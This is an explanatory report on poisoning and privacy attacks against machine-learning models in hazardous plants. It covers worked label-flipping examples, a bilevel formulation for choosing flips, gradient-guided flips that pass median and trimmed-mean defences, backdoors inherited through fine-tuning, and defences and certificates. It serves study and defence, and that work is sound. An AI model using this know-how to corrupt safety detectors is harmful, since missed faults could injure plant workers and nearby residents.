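# Label poisoning, membership inference and model inversion: how these attacks on machine learning work and what they could do in hazardous industrial plants

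## How industrial models learn from data and where attackers can reach them

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from recorded examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes in new data and returns a prediction. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters. Waterworks, refineries, chemical plants and power stations use such models to spot failing equipment, to warn operators and, in a few cases, to run part of the process directly. Because the rule comes from data, an attacker who can change the training data can change the rule. The finished model also carries traces of that data, so an attacker who can query it may learn about the records used to train it.

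Both kinds of attack are studied in a field called adversarial machine learning. In its taxonomy of the field, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first data poisoning attacks to 2006, when they targeted software that generated signatures of computer worms, and 2008, when they targeted spam filters. NIST distinguishes predictive models, which return a category or a number, from generative models, which produce text or images, and notes that predictive models are still the main kind used in industry.

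Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that predictive models typically sit close to that equipment, while large language models typically sit in the business network, sometimes working on data exported from the plant. Nine security agencies from seven countries issued the guidance, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

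### Training on labelled readings

In an invented example, a pump pushes liquid down a pipe while two sensors measure pressure and flow. The plant stores both readings as a record once a minute. In normal operation, a record might show 6.1 bar and 40 cubic metres an hour. If something blocks the outlet, pressure might rise to 9.4 bar and flow might drop to 12 cubic metres an hour. An engineer gives each of 10,000 such records a label, either "normal" or "dangerous". Training a model on labelled records is called supervised learning.

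A very simple model for this job weighs the two readings against each other and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = 1.5 × (pressure − 8) − 0.1 × (flow − 25)

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *p* is the confidence score for "dangerous", which is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The score for "normal" is 1 − *p*. The ordinary record gets a *p* of about 0.01 and the blocked-outlet record about 0.97. The plant picks a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the model raises an alarm when *p* is above it.

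Training produces the weights 1.5 and 0.1. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values and computes a loss for every record, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the labelled answer. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats the process until the average loss stops falling.

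With the correct label, the blocked-outlet record has a loss of about 0.03 and hardly changes the weights. In label flipping, an attacker changes the label to "normal" and leaves the readings alone, and the loss rises to about 3.4. For this type of model, a record's pull on the score *z* is proportional to the gap between *p* and the label (1 for "dangerous", 0 for "normal"). Flipping the label widens that gap from 0.03 to 0.97, so the record pulls about thirty times as hard, and in the opposite direction.

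One flipped label in thousands changes little, but flipping a few labels can have a large effect if they mark dangerous conditions, because these are rare in most plants. Suppose the engineer trains on 8,000 of the records and only 80 of those are dangerous. Flipping 40 of the dangerous labels changes half a percent of the training set but marks half of the dangerous examples as normal. If the 80 readings look much alike, a model flexible enough to fit them will then classify such readings as dangerous with a confidence near 0.5, instead of close to 1.

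The other 2,000 records form the test set, which the engineer keeps aside to check the model on data not used in training. Overall accuracy is a poor check because, with 20 dangerous records among the 2,000, a model that always answers "normal" scores 99%. The true-positive rate (the share of dangerous records the model catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of normal records it wrongly flags) are more useful. A model that catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise about 59 alarms, about 40 of them false. The test protects against false labels only if its own labels are sound. If the same person or the same faulty rule labelled all 10,000 records, a corrupted model can still score very well.

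Training adjusts a model to lower its loss only on the training records. A large model can therefore overfit, meaning that it fits those records more closely than equally typical readings from outside the set. It might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a record it trained on and 0.90 for a nearly identical record it did not. Membership inference exploits such gaps. The pump model above can memorise very little because it has only three parameters, but networks with millions of parameters can memorise much more.

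Plants also use models that need no labels in the strict sense. An anomaly detector learns from a period of normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Somebody still has to decide which period counts as normal, which in effect labels all the data in it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect the highest reward. The simulator and the reward definition so take the place of labelled records.

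### From the sensor to the retrained model

Many people can affect a sensor reading before it reaches the training algorithm. Technicians recalibrate sensors, and anyone who gets physically close to one can tamper with it or replace it. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, raise this risk for nuclear plants that add networked sensors to their existing instruments. These sensors often send data over wireless links and come from several vendors, and some have passwords written into their code. As a result, many more people may be able to intercept or alter a reading than have physical access to the sensors.

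A sensor reading goes to a local controller, then to the supervisory system that operators watch, and then to the historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements over time. Control engineers can change scaling and limits along the way. Process engineers, analysts and often suppliers read the historian. CISA urges owners to establish who can view or modify this data and how vendors reach it, particularly from a cloud service or from abroad. Collecting the data in one place also creates a risk, because an intruder can use it to plan a more targeted attack on the process. Pressure readings used to be ephemeral, but CISA says that a reading used to train a model may remain "stored (statistically)" in the model's parameters, and deleting it from the historian does not remove it from the model.

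Labels come from elsewhere, and plants may guard them less carefully than the measurements. Three sources are common:

- Engineers label by hand, relying on memory and shift logs.
- Contractors or vendors supply maintenance records, and the entry "replaced seal" becomes the label "pump failure" for the preceding week.
- An automatic rule labels in bulk, for instance "dangerous" whenever pressure stays above 9 bar for a minute.

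Changing the limit in a labelling rule from 9 bar to 10 relabels every record in between, whereas editing a hand-made label changes only one, and the rule change looks like ordinary configuration work. El-Khatib and Madani say poisoning could reach a nuclear plant's predictive model through manipulated sensor logs and vendor-supplied maintenance data. The model might then classify the early signs of a fault as harmless. They reason from laboratory attacks on other kinds of data and report no case in a working plant.

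Training may take place on site, at the vendor's or in a rented data centre. The people who run it can read the whole training set and change the code. NIST lists control of the source code as an attacker capability separate from control of the data, and names third-party libraries as one way to gain it. Developers seldom build large models from scratch, and instead take a base model that someone else trained and adjust it with their own data. El-Khatib and Madani argue that this adjustment is unlikely to erase a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A plant that owns a "custom" model could therefore inherit a backdoor without knowing.

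A deployed model runs on a controller, a plant server or a vendor's cloud service. Anyone who can copy the model file has its parameters. Everyone else can only query the model, by sending it readings and receiving a label or a confidence score. Operators see the output on a screen, analysts see it on a dashboard, and a cloud host may log all the readings and outputs. Falsifying a reading at this stage to change the model's output is called evasion, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

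A model can become less accurate when the process changes, for example when the plant fits a new pump or the feedstock varies. Engineers call this drift and usually correct it by retraining the model on recent data. CISA recommends this kind of continuous updating and, in the same passage, warns operators to watch for data poisoning. The two recommendations conflict somewhat, because each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to insert false records. Retraining can also carry one model's errors into the next. If a model raises many false alarms, operators may start dismissing real ones too, and if the plant then labels every dismissed alarm "normal", the next model can learn to ignore real faults.

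CISA prefers a layout in which the plant pushes data outwards and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This keeps an intruder who has taken over the model away from the controllers, but it does not stop false readings or flipped labels from travelling outwards with the genuine ones.

### The term "data entry point"

All of these places, from the sensor to the query screen, are what this report calls data entry points, places where data passes into or out of a model's training or use. The phrase comes from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems. Its undated reference page for auditors, *Data Entry Point Attacks*, uses the full expression "AI Data Entry Point Vulnerabilities". One audit criterion requires an organisation to consider such vulnerabilities, and another requires it to examine "potential entry points for attacks".

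ForHumanity defines the vulnerabilities as ones where an adversary "manipulates the data in order to attack, alter, or otherwise corrupt" a system's purpose. This fits data poisoning well, but ForHumanity also lists membership inference, model inversion and several related attacks, which mostly extract data from a model without changing it. The definition could be stretched to cover them, since an attacker who sends carefully chosen queries does manipulate an input. It seems more likely that ForHumanity based the definition on poisoning and evasion, then added attacks that don't fit it. The same page states that violations of confidentiality matter most under European data protection law, which would be odd if manipulation were what defined the category.

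ForHumanity's list describes model inversion as reconstructing an input sample, but the audit criterion uses the phrase "infer the model parameters" to explain it. Most researchers would call that model extraction, which means training a copy of a model from its answers. An auditor who followed the criterion's explanation would look for theft of the model and could miss leakage of the data.

Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks by direction in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. Poisoning runs from data to model, membership inference and model inversion from model to data, and extraction from one model to another.

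### What the attacks need and what they yield

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning | Training or retraining | Power to change some labels; no view of the model | A model that errs widely, or only on chosen conditions |
| Membership inference | Use | A candidate record and the model's output for it, ideally with confidence scores | A probable yes or no: this record was in the training set |
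| Model inversion | Use | Many queries, or the parameters, and often some background knowledge | An approximate reconstruction of training data or of a hidden attribute |

Security engineers distinguish three kinds of harm: to integrity (the system gives right answers), availability (people can use it when they need it) and confidentiality (its secrets stay secret). Label poisoning can damage either of the first two. If the pump model misses blocked outlets but otherwise works, the attacker has violated its integrity. If it raises so many false alarms that the operators switch it off, the attacker has taken away its availability without touching the computer it runs on. Membership inference and model inversion violate confidentiality. NIST follows the research field in calling them "privacy" attacks, and uses the term for the secrets of a model as well as those of its data. The term is slightly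 misleading for a plant, where the sensitive information is rarely personal and is more likely to concern how the process runs and what condition the equipment is in.

An attacker's success also depends on how much of the system they can see. White-box access means seeing a model's internal parameters, and black-box access means seeing only its outputs. NIST uses a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and anything between that and only being able to query the model is grey-box. This is a sensible worst case for poisoning but makes little sense for membership inference, since an attacker who already has the training data has nothing left to infer. Experiments on leakage therefore need the first definition.

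NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces a system offers in normal operation. This ranking fits a public cloud service better than a plant. Outsiders may be unable to query a refinery's model, while the contractor who built it could still have the parameters on a laptop. An employee with a dashboard falls between the two, with black-box access to the model but a good deal of knowledge about the process. The form of the output also affects what an attacker can learn. The defences ForHumanity lists include limiting the rate of queries and returning only the strongest answer, without its confidence score. Hiding the score deprives operators of useful information, since an alarm with a confidence of 0.51 deserves a different reaction from one at 0.99.

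One attack can also make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan cite experiments in which poisoning made a model markedly more vulnerable to membership inference, so someone who can write to the training set may later learn more about its contents from the finished model. An attacker who extracts a copy of a model can then attempt inversion on the copy, where no query limits or logs apply. In another study Wang and Luan cite, however, a backdoor made a model harder to extract.

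### Four roles for a model in a plant

What a wrong or leaking model can do to a plant depends on who or what acts on its output, and how quickly.

In offline analysis, engineers run a model on stored data and have time to consider the results before acting. CISA gives a similar example involving a fictional generator. Its owner wants 30 days' warning of failures, based on sensor readings and maintenance records, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk in the assessment is that staff might replace equipment too early. A model trained on flipped labels could just as easily make the more dangerous mistake of classing a worn generator as sound, though an engineer with a vibration meter would have a fair chance of noticing the wear in the month before it failed.

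A monitoring model runs on live data and alerts people. Honeywell and TotalEnergies are piloting one at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which uses heat to break heavy oil residues into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. The results are preliminary, and five events are too few to measure how often the system misses an event.

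OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers considered a hypothetical AI system for detecting anomalies in live reactor data. They identified data assurance and explaining the model's reasoning as the two main challenges. Data assurance means evidence that the data is of high quality, well governed and representative. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) quotes the exercise's report as saying that AI is "only as reliable as the information used to train it". Participants suggested independent verification of data and an audit trail.

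Some models go further and recommend actions to operators. On 9 November 2026 Evonik Oxeno, a German maker of chemicals with four carbon atoms, said it had put such models into live use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The company calls them "gray-box models" because they combine machine learning with equations for the chemistry; the term does not refer here to an attacker's access. An article that Evonik published a week later gives examples of the questions they address: which temperatures are best, how to run a column and what a change in raw material will do. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations. At one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators received a model-based dashboard in late 2024. Because the models are trained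 on simulations, a false sensor reading cannot corrupt the training data directly, but an altered assumption in the simulator could corrupt a great many records at once. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would remove or at least change that review.

In closed-loop control, the model's output goes straight to the equipment. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would stay active. It introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa claims that the agents cut the use of steam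 and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, by 10% to 15% and that operators intervened manually far less often, though a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

A selling point of AI control is that operators intervene less often, but this is also a security concern because they have fewer chances to notice a problem. CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. If that happens, the plant has to rely on equipment that does not depend on the model, above all the safety instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit.

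## Flipped labels in the attack detector of a water-treatment plant

A water company can train a model to detect tampering with its controls. An intruder who can edit the training labels may be able to make the model miss that tampering. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues tested this on a simulated plant at Edinburgh Napier University (*Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, 2025).

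The simulation imitates the chlorination of drinking water. Cold water represents the raw supply and hot water represents chlorine. A software copy of an industrial controller runs two pumps and a valve to meet a week of demand from a small city. The researchers recorded the plant in normal operation and under attack. Some attacks changed the setting for the tank level, others changed the setting for the temperature, and the rest falsified several sensors at once. The temperature in the tank depends on how much hot water goes in, so a false temperature setting corresponds roughly to a wrong dose of chlorine.

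Moradpoor and colleagues collected about 3.1 million records and used 120,000 of them, half benign and half from attacks. They trained the detector on 96,000 of these and tested it on the other 24,000. Each record held four measurements (temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and the voltage of the cold-water pump) and a label, "benign" or "attack". They call it an anomaly detector, but it learns from labelled examples of both classes, unlike detectors that learn from normal operation alone.

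The team trained a logistic regression model (the kind used in the pump example above), a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network. An SVM places the boundary between two classes so that it leaves the widest possible margin on either side. With correct labels, logistic regression missed 12 of about 12,000 attack records and the SVM missed none, but both raised several times as many false alarms as the neural network.

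The researchers then flipped from 10% to 70% of the training labels, in steps of ten points, and retrained logistic regression and the SVM. They flipped labels either at random or in a targeted way, choosing the records furthest from the model's decision boundary, which it classifies most confidently. The table shows the share of attacks each model caught, calculated from the published counts, and its AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen attack record above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

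| Model | Training labels | Attacks caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Correct | 99.9% | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | Random flips | 0% | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | Targeted flips | about 19% | 0.655 |
| SVM | Correct | 100% | 0.802 |
| SVM | Random flips | 0% | 0.49 |
| SVM | Targeted flips | about 23% | 0.65 |

Moradpoor and colleagues do not state what share of the labels they flipped to get these figures, and they show accuracy and recall (another name for the true-positive rate) at each share only as curves, without printed values. They also report that after random flipping, logistic regression caught no attacks and missed 11,993, but their test set held 12,007 attack records and 11,993 benign ones. Either the reported count contains a small error or the two classes were swapped somewhere in the analysis.

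The table also seems to contradict the study's conclusion that targeted flipping does more damage. The likely reason is that random flips did little until about half of the labels were false, as the curves show. With 30% flipped, about 70% of the records that look like attacks are still labelled "attack". A flexible model scores them near 0.7, still above a threshold of 0.5, so the detector's classifications hardly change. Above 50%, most labels are false and the classifications reverse. The zeros in the table therefore probably come from runs with at least half of the labels flipped. A plant would have a good chance of noticing so many flips, since half of its confirmed attacks would be labelled "benign".

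Targeted flips began to degrade the models at a lower share of flipped labels than random flips did, and the resulting errors were more dangerous. Random flips reduced accuracy faster than recall, so the extra errors were mostly false alarms, whereas targeted flips reduced recall faster, so the models missed more attacks. The SVM tolerated a higher share of targeted flips than logistic regression, but the two performed almost equally well under random flips. Moradpoor and colleagues conclude that neural networks also resist targeted flipping better, but they tested theirs only against evasion attacks.

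The use of a simulation is not the only difference between the experiment and a working plant. Half of the records came from attacks, whereas attacks on a real waterworks are rare. The smallest share of labels flipped was 10%, or 9,600 labels, so the experiment does not show how a few dozen well-chosen flips would affect a detector trained on few attack records.

### Why the choice of records matters

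Suppose a plant trains a simple alarm on ten readings from one sensor. Engineers labelled 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 as normal and 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 as dangerous. The algorithm averages each class, which gives 50 and 90, and sets the alarm threshold halfway between them, at 70.

An attacker relabels 80 and 85 as normal. The normal average rises to 59.3 because it now includes two high readings, and the dangerous average rises to 95 because it no longer includes its two lowest readings. The threshold moves to 77.1, and a reading of 75 no longer raises the alarm.

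If the attacker relabels 95 and 100 instead, the normal average rises more, to 63.6, but the dangerous average falls to 85. The two changes partly cancel out, so the threshold moves only to 74.3 and a reading of 75 still raises the alarm.

For this alarm, the most harmful flips are close to the boundary, but the water study flipped the records furthest from it. Which records matter most depends on the algorithm. In logistic regression, distant records are a natural target because, as in the pump example, a confidently classified record strongly affects the fit once its label is false. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that distant flips are a poor choice against an SVM, because they are easy to spot and this type of SVM tolerates outliers. They expect more damage from flipping the support vectors, the records on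 or near the margin that determine the boundary. This may partly explain why the SVM in the water study withstood the attack for longer, which Moradpoor and colleagues attribute to its ability to draw a curved boundary.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

An attacker with a limited number of flips wants the ones that do the most harm after training. Let *xᵢ* be the readings in record *i*, *yᵢ* its correct label and *y′ᵢ* the label after the attack. The attacker's problem is then:

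maximise *H*(*θ*(*y′*)) over all *y′* that differ from *y* in at most *k* labels

where *θ*(*y′*) is the *θ* that minimises (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*θ*; *xᵢ*, *y′ᵢ*)

The second line is ordinary training, where *θ* stands for the parameters and *ℓ* is the loss on each of the *n* records, including those with false labels. In the first line, the attacker searches for the set of flips that makes the trained model do the most harm *H*, for instance by missing the most attacks. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker has to solve the training problem in the second line to judge each set of flips.

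In the ten-reading example, *θ* is just the threshold, and an attacker could try all 45 ways to choose two records. Trying every way to flip 1% of the 96,000 labels in the water study is impossible, because the number of combinations has more than 2,300 digits and each would require training a new model. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts, such as ranking the records by some estimate of their influence.

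Accounts of who studied the problem first differ slightly. Bal and colleagues credit a 2012 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues with showing that a few flipped labels can badly damage an SVM. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) describes the same paper as a study of specially crafted training points. Biggio's group had already published *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* in 2011, which proposed a defence that corrects the SVM's table of similarities between records for the expected effect of flipped labels. Bal and colleagues point out that the correction assumes every label flips independently and with equal probability, but an attacker has no reason to flip labels that way.

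Xiao and colleagues (2012) then formulated the budgeted attack as a bilevel problem, again for SVMs. Their 2015 attacks search for the flips that maximize the difference in error between a model trained on the false labels and one trained on the correct labels. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), another group solved a version of the problem by changing the labels step by step in the direction that increased the harm. The resulting flips also damaged models whose parameters the attacker could not see.

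### Flips guided by the gradient

In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) found an attack that needs much less computation, for models that learn from several contributors at once. In each round of training, every contributor computes a gradient from its own records. The gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and so sets the direction of the next adjustment. A server averages the gradients and updates the model. One contributor is dishonest and can change only labels.

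The dishonest contributor picks the flips that turn the averaged gradient as far as possible from the direction it would have without them. In two-class logistic regression, flipping a label adds the record's readings to its gradient contribution or subtracts them from it, regardless of which other labels are flipped. The contributor can therefore score each record separately and flip the labels of the highest-scoring records. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice within the budget would turn the gradient further in that round. They do not claim that making the best choice in every round produces the most harmful attack over the whole of training.

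They tested the method on images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, averaging six runs. Accuracy fell, or training became unstable, with as few as 5% of the labels changed, and guided flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones. Two other results matter for defenders:

- For the same total number of flips, access to more records often did more harm than permission to flip more of them. Flipping a fifth of the labels in half of the data, for example, would tend to be worse than flipping every label in a tenth of it, because the attacker has more records to choose from.
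- The dishonest gradients were almost the same size as honest ones, between 0.04% and 2.8% larger on average. A server that rejects unusually large gradients would let them through.

The attack also worked when the server replaced the average with a median, or dropped the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. Both methods are supposed to limit the influence of a dishonest contributor.

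These results require an attacker who can read the model's parameters in every round and choose new flips each time. A contractor who edits a maintenance database months before training has to choose the flips once, without seeing the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that such an attacker could train a substitute model on whatever data is available, but they expect this to weaken the attack. Until somebody repeats their results with flips fixed in advance, they are best taken as an upper range for what label changes alone can do.

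### Ordinary labelling errors

Engineers also mislabel records by mistake, so the damage from careless labelling is a useful baseline for judging an attack. Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random in two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. The third kind of model in their study, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

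| Data and model | Correct labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

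The random forest lost less than one point even with a fifth of its labels wrong, probably because a false label affects only some of the trees and the others outvote them. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences of half a point mean little. The images also belong to ten classes, so with 20% of labels flipped, each of the nine wrong classes accounts for only about 2% of the labels on a given kind of image. In a detector with two classes, all the false labels on a given class are the same, so the results may not apply.

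The ten-reading alarm shows why random labelling errors tend to do less harm than deliberate ones. Its readings are symmetrical around 70, so for every pair of flips that raises the threshold, another pair lowers it by the same amount. If an engineer mislabels two readings by chance, the threshold may move, but on average it stays at 70, whereas an attacker chooses the pair that raises it to 77.1.

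Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They write that many algorithms cope well with random label noise, but that deliberate flips can exploit the way a particular algorithm learns and are harder to defend against, both in theory and in practice.

However, honest errors can also follow a pattern. The readings 80 and 85 are the mildest of the dangerous ones, and an engineer in a hurry could easily label both as normal. A labelling rule with its limit set too high would do so every time. The resulting model would be identical to one an attacker had corrupted, so an investigator couldn't establish intent from the model alone. They would need a history of who changed which label and when, which the audit trail suggested by participants in the OECD NEA exercise could provide. The cause hardly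 matters for the plant's safety, but it does matter for choosing a defence. A method that assumes scattered, independent errors can fail against a consistent mistake as well as an attack.

### Relabelling, robust losses and adversarial training

Relabelling by neighbours is the simplest of the common defences. For each record, the algorithm finds the records with the most similar readings and changes the label if enough of them have a different one. This assumes that similar readings deserve the same label and that most labels in any neighbourhood are correct. In the ten-reading example, after the attacker has relabelled 80 and 85 as "normal", the three nearest neighbours of 80 are 85, 90 and 95. Two of them are still labelled "dangerous", so the algorithm corrects 80, and it corrects 85 in the same way. If the attacker had also flipped 90, most of the neighbours of 80 and 85 would have had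 false labels, and both records would have stayed "normal".

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attacker who deliberately exploits this weakness while using false labels to plant a backdoor. Flipped points placed close together lower one another's suspicion scores, because each has other falsely labelled points among its neighbours. The defender also has to choose how many neighbours to consult without knowing which number would work best against the attack.

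Relabelling can do harm even when there is no attack. In a test by Bal and colleagues on a synthetic set of 2,000 points in two classes, it cut an SVM's accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1% when all the labels were correct, presumably by overwriting correct labels near the boundary between the classes. This happened even though they had tuned the method to the true share of false labels, which a real plant would not know. In a plant, rare dangerous records are especially at risk of being relabelled as normal, since most of their neighbours may be normal.

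Robust losses limit how much any one record can pull on the model. In the pump example, the blocked-outlet record has a confidence score *p* of 0.97. If an attacker flips its label, its pull under the usual logarithmic loss equals *p*, or 0.97. If the loss is instead the difference between *p* and the label, the pull is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.03, and the false label has almost no effect.

This works only if the model is already roughly right about the record, so correct labels have to dominate early in training. When a correctly labelled record shows a new kind of danger in the plant and the model scores it as safe, that record also pulls with a strength of only 0.03, and the model may never learn from it. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, an attacker who knows about the loss can concentrate on borderline records, where false labels keep the most influence.

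Bal and colleagues propose a different approach, FLORAL, which attacks the model during training. An SVM assigns each training record a weight, and the records with the largest weights influence the boundary most. In each round, FLORAL randomly selects some of these records, flips their labels, takes one training step on the altered data and recalculates the weights. This should make the final boundary depend less on any small group of labels. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent on the synthetic data, averaged over five runs.

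| Labels flipped by the attacker | Plain SVM | SVM with neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 95.7 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 82.3 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 77.1 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |

FLORAL does clearly better when 15% or more of the labels are flipped, and it loses almost no accuracy when the labels are correct. However, its accuracy is higher with 15% of labels flipped than with 10%, so a gap of about one point should not count for much.

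Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on real text by classifying 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative after flipping 40% of the most influential labels. FLORAL reached 86.4%, against 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model trained on the same labels. A plain SVM using features from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, so most of the improvement came from switching to an SVM rather than from FLORAL's adversarial training. Neighbour relabelling reached 70.6%, well below the result with no defence.

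FLORAL assumes that a real attacker will target roughly the same influential records as the simulated one. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well against other attacks, though it withstood several earlier ones, including those of Xiao's group. If the training set already contains false labels, FLORAL corrects only 25% to 35% of them and relies on the smoother boundary to limit the effect of the rest.

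FLORAL could also cause problems when dangerous events are rare. In an SVM, the weights in the two classes must add up to the same total. If there are 80 dangerous records and thousands of normal ones, many of the dangerous records will have large weights, and FLORAL would keep flipping their labels. A plant would have to check that its model could still learn to recognize dangerous records.

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to graph neural networks, which are models for linked records. Its simulated attacker selects the records that fit least well with their neighbours and gives each one the label that raises the model's loss the most.

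### Certificates that a prediction survives

None of these defences comes with a guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods have failed against attackers who adapted to them. A certificate offers a guarantee for one prediction at a time. It gives a number *r* and proves that the model would return the same answer for a given reading no matter which *r* training labels somebody changed.

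Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by adding noise of their own. In principle, the defender trains a great many models, each time flipping every label with probability *q*, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided, a few more flips cannot change the winner. When the winning answer has a share *v* of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as

*r* ≤ ln(4*v*(1 − *v*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

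With *v* at 0.99 and *q* at 0.3, this certifies four flips. Raising *q* to 0.45 certifies 80, but a 99% vote is hard to get from models trained with almost half their labels randomly flipped. For linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the vote mathematically, which removes the need to train the thousands of models.

In a test on pictures of dogs and fish, their classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. But their classifier was less accurate than an undefended one under normal conditions, scoring 94.5% rather than 99.1% at telling handwritten ones from sevens.

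A second method, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, splits the training records into separate groups without looking at their labels. The defender trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. Each flipped label affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a pump reading, 41 for "dangerous" and 9 for "normal", and the plant treats a tie as an alarm. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the alarm still sounds whichever 16 labels an attacker flips.

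The drawback for a plant is that each model is trained on little data. If 8,000 records include 80 dangerous ones, splitting them into 50 groups leaves each model with one or two dangerous examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduce this problem by looking inside each model to calculate how many flips it would take to change its vote, whereas the older method assumes that one is enough. On a standard set of colour photographs, ten groups analysed in this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips (in the median) than 1,000 groups under the older method. With ten groups, each model in the plant would have about eight dangerous examples.

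The exact calculation by Mohgaonkar and colleagues applies to an idealised neural network of infinite width, which behaves like a simpler model that is easier to analyse mathematically. They use looser bounds for ordinary networks. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) introduced the first exact certificates of this type. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that the 2024 method was practical only for a few hundred training records, whereas their own can handle standard image collections.

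A certificate shows that a limited number of flipped labels would not change the model's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the model would have missed a blocked outlet even with correct labels, the certificate applies to that wrong answer too. The plant also has to decide how many false labels to assume. A certificate for 16 flips does not cover a single edit to a labelling rule that relabels hundreds of records, so the plant still has to control who can change the rule.

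## Mislabelled triggers in a nuclear reactor event classifier

Flipped labels made the water-treatment detectors less accurate overall, so a test on correctly labelled records could reveal the damage. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally unless the trigger appears in its input. In *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (2023), Spirito, Kerby and colleagues planted backdoors, which they call Trojans, in models that recognise events in a nuclear reactor. They worked at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) and at Idaho State University.

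### Data from two simulated reactors

All the reactor records came from simulators. One data set came from Asherah, a virtual plant of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each record holds over 90 measurements, such as pump speeds and flows and the position of the control rods, and is labelled either "steady state" or "transient".

The other data set comes from GPWR, a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. It has over 110,000 records of 27 measurements ("features") each, including containment pressure, steam-generator pressure and electrical output. The labels cover normal operation and 11 kinds of transient, including the trip of a feedwater pump and the loss of one or all of the coolant pumps. Telling twelve classes apart is harder than telling two apart, and before the attacks the models classified about 80% of GPWR records correctly, compared with 97% to 99% of Asherah records.

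### How a trigger acquires a false label

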